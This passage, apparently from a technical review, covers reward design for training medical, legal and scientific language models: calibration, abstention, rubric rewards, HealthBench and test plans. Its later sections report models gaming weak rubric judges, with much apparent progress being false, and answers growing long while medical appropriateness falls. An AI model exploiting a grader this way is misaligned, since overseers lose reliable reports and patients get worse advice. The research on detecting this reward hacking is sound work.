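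The approach also worked on medical data. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patients, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. The calibration error for a single diagnosis was 0.34 after training with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.02 after RLCR.

A model can also give a probability for each possible answer. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) train a model to do this, with a reward of −1 if the probabilities don't add up to 1. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B had an average calibration error of 0.180 on MedQA, MedXpertQA and MMLU-Pro with this method, compared with 0.318 when it stated only one confidence. Accuracy was about the same. Most of the improvement came from asking for the full distribution, since the untrained model already had an error of 0.202 when it gave one, compared with 0.425 when it gave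 a single number.

For open questions, where the model can't list every answer, Wang and colleagues include a "none of the above" option to which the model can assign some of the probability. Removing that option raised the untrained model's calibration error on these questions from 0.331 to 0.501.

A sample output in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* shows why the extra option matters. For a patient coughing up blood, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which leaves no probability for lung cancer or any other disease. On HotpotQA questions with missing information, the three-answer version of RLCR also gave confidences that added up to 100%, although all three answers were wrong more than 70% of the time. As a result, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the one-answer version.

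### Credit for abstaining

A simpler reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the model's chance of being right is above

$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With k = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the model should answer "appendicitis", for an average score of 0.2. With k = 3, the threshold is 75%, so it should abstain, because answering would score −0.6 on average. Ordinary training has k = 0 and a threshold of 0%, so guessing is always worthwhile.

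The developer has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, which is a medical judgement that varies with the disease. Answering "I don't know" also discards information, for example that the patient almost certainly has one of two conditions.

Early in training, if the model can solve only 20% of the cases and k is 1, abstaining looks better than answering on almost all of them. Once all 8 attempts at a question abstain, that question gives GRPO no further training signal. Starting with a small k and raising it as the model improves would reduce this risk.

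Another way to reward abstention is to include unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is to say that the answer can't be known. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data restored much of the lost behaviour and only slightly reduced accuracy on solvable problems. The "unknown" keys in the recomputed MedCalc-Bench data may have had a similar effect.

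Unanswerable questions are easy to write in mathematics, because deleting a necessary number makes a problem unsolvable. A medical case with a missing test result may still have a most likely diagnosis, so an expert has to confirm that abstaining is right. The benchmark in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) includes medical multiple-choice questions with an explicit option to abstain, and versions of those questions that omit part of the context. Such pairs would also be useful for training, because if the unanswerable questions came from a different source than the answerable ones, a model could learn to recognize their style instead of noticing what is missing.

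### Several acceptable answers

The patient with abdominal pain has one condition, and the doctor doesn't yet know which. Other questions have two acceptable answers. A blood count and a urine test would each be a reasonable next step for the same patient, and if the answer key lists only one of them, a model that chooses the other is penalized for a good answer.

Puri and colleagues replace the single correct answer with a set of acceptable ones. The model gives K different answers, and the reward is the number that are in the set. They compared a model trained this way to give three diagnoses with a model trained to give one, which they sampled three times. On DDXPlus, the three-diagnosis model averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for the single-diagnosis model, and wrote 43% fewer tokens. But its first diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the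 other model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so training doesn't push the model to put the best one first. This would make the method a poor choice for a tool whose users read only the first diagnosis.

Exam questions also often have more than one valid answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues took 1,149 MedQA questions for which experts had noted every valid answer and re-marked the answer lists from their best-ranking model. Under the original keys, 233 lists were correct. Another 43 contained an answer that the experts considered valid but the key did not. Of the 233 correct lists, 78 were for questions with only one valid answer. The other 155 were for questions with several, and the model found all of them in 55 cases. The marking program required nearly identical wording, so it probably missed some correct answers.

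Experts can also disagree about which answers are acceptable. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compares models with the St. Gallen 2025 panel, a group of breast cancer specialists, on treatment decisions without a clear answer. The models' first choice matched the panel's 54% to 64% of the time. On questions with more than two options, agreement was 77% to 89% when either of a model's top two choices could count. Training on the panel's first choice alone would therefore penalize many answers that a large minority of specialists might defend. A developer could instead accept any option supported by, for example, at least a quarter of the panel, but then the model would get the same reward for a minority view as for the majority view.

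### How reasoning models handle clinical uncertainty

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess this kind of judgement. Each question gives a description of a patient, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new finding. The student then judges how the finding changes the likelihood that the diagnosis or treatment is right. For the man who became breathless after his knee replacement, a question might read: "You suspect a pulmonary embolism. An ultrasound scan of his leg shows no clot. Is an embolism now much less likely, less likely, unchanged, more likely or much more likely?"

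A panel of experts answers first, and the usual scoring gives each answer partial credit by dividing its votes by those for the most common answer. If six of ten experts choose "less likely", three "unchanged" and one "much less likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. This reflects disagreement better than accepting only one answer, but as a training reward it would still teach the model to always pick the panel's most common answer.

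*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents 750 such questions from ten medical datasets and compares models with 1,070 students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 senior physicians. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but not the senior residents or physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.6% and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 58.5%, although o1-preview usually did better than GPT-4o on other medical tests.

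The published version of the study covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, reasoning models chose the extreme answers too often and failed to recognize when a finding should change nothing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5%. But o3, also a reasoning model, had the highest score, 67.8%, so reasoning training doesn't always lower scores. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for current ones.

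In another clinical test, Omar et al. (2025) found that even the most accurate models expressed almost the same confidence in wrong answers as in right ones. The American hospital group Mass General Brigham describes a 2026 study in which 21 models were good at naming the final diagnosis from complete data but weak at the open-ended start of a case, when there is little information. A right-or-wrong reward on exam cases with complete data gives a model practice only at naming the final diagnosis.

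### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

These clinical comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on a model's confidence. GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in many other ways, and both had other kinds of training that could affect their confidence. A proper test would measure the same model's confidence before and after reinforcement learning.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward. On the six unfamiliar tests, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, while accuracy hardly changed. On HotpotQA the error fell, but mainly because the model got more answers right. The figures imply that the model's average stated confidence was about 93% before training and nearly 100% on both sets of tests afterwards. The model was therefore already overconfident, and training made it slightly more so.

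*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. During GRPO training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, even when its answers were wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which covers mathematics and programming, also concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately.

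Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated a more specific cause, GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it according to the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

| Algorithm | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.67 |
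| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.68 |

RLCR's reward shows why the division matters. Suppose four attempts answer "appendicitis" with 60% confidence and four with 90%. If the patient has appendicitis, the 90% attempts score 0.15 more than the 60% attempts (0.99 against 0.84). If not, they score 0.45 less (−0.81 against −0.36). If 60% of such patients have appendicitis, the 90% attempts score 0.09 less on average.

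Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between gains and losses. The bolder attempts get an advantage of +1 when they are right and −1 when they are wrong. Since they are right 60% of the time, their advantage averages +0.2, and the model becomes more confident. A developer who uses a probability reward with GRPO should therefore leave out the division, as Wang and colleagues did.

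Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence, at least in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Bereket and Leskovec's explanation covers only models that are rewarded for the probabilities they state, and most medical training uses no such rewards. No published study appears to have measured a medical model's calibration on clinical cases before and after training with only a right-or-wrong reward. Puri and colleagues give no figure for the untrained model on DDXPlus, so their result shows that the choice of reward matters, but not that the right-or-wrong reward made the model worse.

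### Court decisions as answer keys

A scan or an operation often settles which medical diagnosis was right. A court's decision ends a legal dispute, but legal philosophers disagree about whether the court has found an answer that already existed.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it may not settle whether a child can drive a toy electric car there, because its writers used general words and didn't have that case in mind. Someone then has to choose between peace in the park and the children's pleasure. Hart thought judges in such cases use discretion and, in effect, make new law.

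He did not think all law was like this. Most cases fall clearly inside or outside a rule. He also rejected the idea that the law is whatever the courts say it is, and compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer can still misapply the scoring rule.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that judges have no such freedom. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), he discussed *Riggs v Palmer*, a New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law and bind judges even when no rule settles the case.

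"Hard Cases" (1975) argues that one side usually has a right to win even when no rule settles the dispute. The judge has to discover that right by finding the principles that best justify the existing statutes and precedents as a whole. Dworkin didn't think anyone could do this mechanically, and he expected reasonable lawyers to disagree and judges to make mistakes.

Hart and Dworkin both allow that a court can be wrong, so neither view supports treating every outcome as a correct answer key. They differ most on hard cases. If Hart is right, a question about a case the law left open had no single correct answer before the ruling, so the developer should accept either side or ask the model for the probability of each outcome. If Dworkin is right, the question already had a correct answer, and the ruling is good but fallible evidence of it. A dissent is then a reason to doubt the key, but not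 a reason to accept the losing answer as well.

The ten judges who ruled on *Donoghue v Stevenson* split evenly over whether the case could go ahead. May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that, she said, contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue on and instead sued the manufacturer for negligence. The first judge let her case go ahead. The appeal court in Edinburgh threw it out, with one judge dissenting, and in 1932 the House of Lords revived it by three votes to two.

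A dataset built from the Edinburgh decision would record "no" as the answer to whether the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, and one built from the final decision would record "yes". On Hart's view, if the earlier precedents left the question open, the House of Lords made "yes" the correct answer in 1932. On Dworkin's view, if the House of Lords was right, "yes" was already correct in 1931, and the answer key based on the Edinburgh decision was wrong.

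Courts can also overturn their own settled law. From the 1980s until 2016, English courts convicted people of murder if they took part in another crime while foreseeing that a companion might commit murder. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that this rule was a mistake, because foresight is only evidence that a person intended to help or encourage the killing, not a substitute for that intention. Answer keys based on the older convictions would record the verdicts correctly but teach a model the rule the court rejected.

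Developers can use court decisions without settling the philosophical argument. Each answer key needs a date, the level of the court, the vote and a record of any appeal. Where the rule is clear and the decision was unanimous, a right-or-wrong reward is reasonable on either view. For split or reversed decisions, developers can ask the model to forecast the probability of the outcome and score its answer with a squared-error penalty.

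The vote is a poor substitute for that probability. A three-to-two decision doesn't mean that the winning side had a 60% chance of winning or of being right. Collections of appeal judgments also contain an unusually large share of hard cases, because people tend to settle disputes whose outcome is obvious. Rewarding only the forecast gives no credit for setting out the best argument on each side, which is much of what a client pays for. Scoring those arguments would require a rubric.

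## Scoring open answers with expert-written rubrics

To score an open answer, an expert lists what a good answer should do and what mistakes a bad one might make. Take the client who asks whether her former employer can stop her from working for a competitor. A lawyer might write four criteria, each with a weight:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the model's answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that a court will enforce the clause only if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require | +8 | Yes |
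| Identifies the facts that matter most, including how long the ban lasts and what confidential information she had | +5 | No |
| Suggests asking the employer to waive or narrow the clause | +3 | Yes |
| Tells her that she can safely ignore the clause | −6 | Yes |

Meeting a negative criterion means making the mistake. Once the judge model has marked all four, a program adds the weights of the met criteria and divides by the total of the positive weights:

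$$R = \frac{8 + 3 - 6}{8 + 5 + 3} = \frac{5}{16} \approx 0.31$$

Without the bad advice, the answer would have scored 11/16, or 0.69. An answer that only told her to ignore the clause would score −0.38, which developers often raise to 0. If all 8 rollouts score below zero, this adjustment gives them the same reward and provides no training signal for GRPO.

Some studies also give points for avoiding mistakes. The possible total is then 22, so this answer scores 11/22 (0.5) and a blank page scores 6/22 (0.27). As with DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1, GRPO's advantages are the same with or without these points, unless the developer raises negative scores to 0.

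Partial credit is useful on hard questions. Eight imperfect answers rarely get identical scores, so GRPO usually has something to learn from.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. The model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. In one, a junior doctor asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 units to 20. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the replies against these criteria.

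Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases in which at least two had marked the same answer against the same criterion. They agreed in the other 77.5%, but would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, because 77% of all their marks were "met".

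HealthBench reports agreement ranging from 55% to 75% on its chosen measure, both between physicians and between physicians and the model grader, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as reliable a grader as another physician, but neither is very reliable.

Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Adding the missing facts should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation.

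HealthBench now has several versions. The table combines scores from OpenAI, *Baichuan-M2* and its successor *Baichuan-M3* (2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

| Version | Contents | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | GPT-4o 32.0, o3 59.8, Baichuan-M2 60.1, Baichuan-M3 65.1 |
| Hard | 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-4o 0.0, o3 31.6, Baichuan-M2 34.7, GPT-5 46.2 |
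| Consensus | 34 criteria that at least two physicians validated | 82.6 to 92.8 for seven OpenAI models |
| Professional (2026) | 525 conversations with clinicians | Physicians 43.7, GPT-5.4 48.1, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians 59.0 |

The physicians in the last row had unlimited time and web access. Their lower score doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 gives better advice, since a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out things the colleague already knows and lose points for it. HealthBench Professional does adjust its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well as the company's frontier models on a combination of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional.

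### From a test to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in two separate runs, one on about 20,000 medical questions and the other on about 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote the criteria for each question using a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. It labelled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

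One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The criteria include calculating the full correction (40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents), recommending only about 150 in the first four hours, and explaining why a partial dose is safer. An exact-match verifier could check the 150 figure but not the explanation.

Gunjal and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. One was a weighted sum like the lawyer's. In the other, the judge read all the criteria and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating given without criteria, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26 is a 30% gain.

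GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The gain on GPQA is smaller but more trustworthy because GPQA is multiple choice.

### Who should write the criteria?

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others.

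| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0 |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Model-written criteria scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' own, which is probably a tie, because a very similar run in the same paper scored 37.2% and results seem to vary by more than that gap. The reference answer mattered more, adding 3.9 points when the judge used criteria and 7.8 when it gave a plain rating. Which model wrote the criteria mattered less. Without reference answers, scores ranged from 31.1% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 34.2% with GPT-4o.

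Weighting the criteria by importance doesn't seem to have helped. Dropping the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and dropping the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls had no effect because models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, so writing pitfalls may be the best use of an expert's time.

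Rubrics cost far more when physicians write them than when a model does. The physicians who reviewed *LiveClin* cost about $24 an hour. At that rate, if each criterion takes five minutes, writing 11 criteria for each of 3,500 questions would take about 3,200 hours and cost $76,000. A model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per question would cost about $63 in total, at the prices *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither estimate includes the reference answers, which are expensive if experts have to write them from scratch.

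*Baichuan-M2*, which presents a 32-billion-parameter medical model, describes a way to split rubric writing between experts and models. Medical experts chose what to assess, a model drafted criteria, and clinicians selected the ones that suited each case and gave them weights from −10 to 10. Models expanded these examples into a larger set, which served as training data for a generator that writes criteria for any new question or conversation.

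On 100 test cases, the generator's criteria matched the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. This standard is loose because GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as matching if they assessed the same aspect of the answer. For example, "recommends 150 milliequivalents" and "recommends 780 milliequivalents" could match because both assess the dose.

### Baichuan-M2's rubric stage

Baichuan-M2's rubric stage came after rule-based training in reasoning. The model answered open questions about consultations, treatment plans and medication, and a language model marked the answers against the generated criteria. In a final stage, Baichuan-M2 talked to simulated patients, and the generator wrote new criteria as each conversation developed.

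The judge had trouble with negative criteria. When asked whether an answer conformed to "recommends an unnecessary scan", for example, the judge tended to assess whether the answer was good instead of whether it recommended the scan. The developers fixed this by writing a separate prompt for negative criteria.

Answers also grew long as the model tried to cover everything. The developers added a bonus of 4/√length, which is 0.2 for an answer of 400 tokens and 0.1 for one of 1,600. An answer earned the bonus only if it scored high and the group as a whole was already doing well. Answers became shorter while the HealthBench score kept rising.

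Baichuan-M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench and 34.7 on the Hard version, higher than every other open model its developers tested. But these scores reflect all of its training, which included extra medical text, 2 million worked examples and three stages of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them how much the rubrics contributed. The rubric criteria were in the same format as HealthBench's, which may have raised the scores.

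### Adding a check of the final answer

An answer can meet many criteria and still reach the wrong conclusion. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore combined a rubric with an explicit check of the final answer. Their pipeline, Dr. SCI, has about 461,000 questions that rules can mark and 545,000 open ones. OpenAI's o3 wrote an average of 14.5 criteria for each open question, using the same four weights as Gunjal and colleagues. The final answer has a weight of 4.

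They compared rewards on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each run used 100,000 questions unless the table lists a different number. GPQA-General is GPQA Diamond rewritten without answer options.

| Reward | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPQA-General (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Right-or-wrong judge, open questions | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Weighted rubric alone, open questions | 48.7 | 18.7 |
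| Rubric and final answer, open questions | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Rules, checkable questions | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Rules on checkable questions, plus rubric and final answer on 53,000 open ones | 54.2 | 24.9 |

Checking the final answer helped on both tests. Mixing the two kinds of question gave the best results, though that run also had 50% more data. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same starting model scores 24.6% on GPQA-General. If that is correct, most of these runs made the model worse at open questions.

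The final answer also counts for less than its weight suggests. With the average number of criteria, it makes up 23% to 35% of the total, so a response with a wrong conclusion could in theory still earn at least 65% by meeting every criterion. Chen, Lin and colleagues mention an optional stricter rule that generally limits wrong answers to half marks, which seems a sensible default.

When only the rubric determined the reward, responses grew beyond 8,192 tokens within 100 steps as the model collected partial credit. Scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.24 when the final answer counted. Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker results to this small spread. But GRPO rescales small differences, so a more likely problem is that the judge's mistakes account for a larger share of those differences.

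The complete recipe, which used far more worked examples before reinforcement learning, reached 63.2% on GPQA Diamond and 32.4% on GPQA-General. Reinforcement learning contributed 4.0 and 6.1 points of those scores, respectively.

Another way to use a rubric is to calculate a separate GRPO advantage for each criterion and average them. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), this raised Qwen3-4B's score on open research questions by 4.88 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.17. This may be because when few rollouts meet a criterion, those that do get a large advantage for it, even if it has little effect on their total score.

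### Criteria written by lawyers

*PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), contains the largest public set of legal rubrics. Qualified lawyers wrote 500 questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them, with 9,092 criteria in total. A finance section has another 600 questions. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, and the lawyers had to choose a description such as "critically important" or "slightly detrimental" before picking the number. The categories include legal accuracy, applying the law to the facts, procedure and handling uncertainty, and a question that asks only who won a case would miss much of this.

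Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed across law and finance. Experts agreed with each other on the marking about as well as with the best model judges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.59 between two experts and 0.61 between GPT-4.1 and the experts. In November 2025, the best model scored 0.50 on the legal questions and 0.37 on the hardest 250.

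Akyürek and colleagues use PRBench only for testing. None of the training experiments described here uses lawyer-written criteria, so the evidence for rubric training comes from medicine and science. The PRBench questions and criteria are public, so a developer could train on them but would then need different questions for testing. Akyürek and colleagues also keep a private set to detect contamination.

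### When the judge makes mistakes

Judges make mistakes on rubrics just as verifiers do on short answers, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two judges. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

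Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was therefore false. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

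The errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. The lawyer's second criterion could lead to the first kind of error, because a judge might accept an answer that mentions how long the ban lasts but not the confidential information. Splitting it into two criteria should help.

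*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes such failures easier to study by planting known biases in a judge. Because the researchers know which biases the model can exploit, they can see when it starts to exploit them. They have also tried an automated agent that looks for that moment in the training logs.

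### When the criteria leave out harm

A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric's criteria are incomplete. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

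Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for including something, while 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Experts can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than they can list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. HealthBench is better balanced, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%.

Adding more negative criteria can't catch every false claim, because nobody can anticipate them all. *Baichuan-M3* instead rewarded factual accuracy separately, extracting individual claims from each answer and checking them against search results. This roughly halved the rates of refuted and uncertain claims, and the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1.

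### When easy points replace the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as the right decision about whether to go to hospital, and is far easier to produce. In a test before training, just naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

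The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. A model judged both. These are the results for the 4B model:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
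| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message.

ProRubric, the proposed repair, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the lawyer's first two criteria form one group and the last two form another. The answer that scored 0.31 would score 0, because it missed the deciding facts in the first group and gave the bad advice in the second. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

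Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. Adding up points therefore causes some of the loss, but most of it remains, and missing criteria of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain part of the rest. Shortening the answers barely helped, so a length bonus like Baichuan-M2's may save readers time without making the advice safer.

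Fine-tuning the 4B model to imitate example answers that came with the rubrics gave a higher appropriateness score than ProRubric, at 66.3, and slightly higher HealthBench coverage. But it lowered the MedQA score by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged. A developer who already has good example answers should at least try imitation before building a rubric reward.

### When the model learns the rubric writer's habits

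Models that write thousands of rubrics tend to repeat the same criteria. If "well organized" appears in most of the rubrics, a model trained on them can earn points on most questions by opening with a bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly ignoring 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All rollouts for a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. For example, the lawyer's rubric might lack the criterion about asking for a waiver in one step and the criterion about the deciding facts in the next.

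Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward good organization and the software independently drops each half the time, both are missing in only a quarter of the training steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved results further.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To check progress on separate test questions, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The late scores are averages over training steps 400 to 600.

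| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score (%) | Late score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the best scores hardly changed. Stopping training at the right moment would have worked better than running either method to the end. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary approach, repairing faulty criteria before training begins.

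As with short answers, regular checks by a stronger judge can show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes less compute, using the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

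## Testing whether the training improves open clinical, legal and scientific work

Developers who train a model on exam-style questions usually test it on more exam-style questions. *Fleming-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, reports accuracy on the multiple-choice versions of its tests, although one of them also has an open-ended version. A hospital can't tell from a good score on such questions whether the training made the model better at questioning a patient or planning treatment.

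### A test plan

The table lists five kinds of test, ordered from least to most like the real work. The tests closer to the real work cost more. The examples use the man who became breathless after his knee replacement.

| Test | Example | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, same format | Another multiple-choice case of sudden breathlessness | The model learned more than the training questions, though it may be exam technique |
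| Same test questions, another format | The same new case without options | The model can produce the answer as well as recognize it |
| Altered questions | The case with its options shuffled, an irrelevant detail added, or the findings changed to fit pneumonia | The model responds to the facts that matter and ignores the rest |
| Open tasks marked by experts | A written plan for his first hour in hospital | The model's written work is better, at least on these cases |
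| Work with real users | Emergency doctors use the model while treating patients | People make better decisions with its help |

Every test should compare the same model before and after training, and the choice of starting model matters. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) uses a sensible mix of tests, with three HealthBench scores based on physicians' rubrics and three sets of multiple-choice questions. But its experiments start from Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not yet trained to act as an assistant. That model scores 22.1 on HealthBench and 0.0 on the Hard version, so training that only taught it to write a proper reply would probably raise both scores.

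A control run can help show whether a model has learned medicine or only how to format its answers. The developer trains a second copy with a reward only for putting answers in the requested format, as Zhu and Kang did in mathematics. However, this reward can make the control less accurate. In a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a format-only reward raised format compliance from 0.438 to 1.000 but cut accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025. Almost any other training would look good compared with that copy, so the developer also needs to report the untrained model's score.

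Expert marking needs more cases than most papers use. If physicians review 200 cases, comparing the model's answers from before and after training without knowing which is which, and prefer the trained model's answer in 57% of them, the true preference rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 64%. A trial with real users would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to reliably detect a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 65%. No such trial of exam-style training appears to have been published.

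### One set of exams, three answer formats

Taveekitworachai and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on changing the answer format. Their experiments with ranked lists also included multiple-choice and short-answer training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either about 20,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA or the 14,400 of these that a model could convert to open form. They also tested AlphaMed, which Liu, Wang and colleagues had trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning on the same multiple-choice questions.

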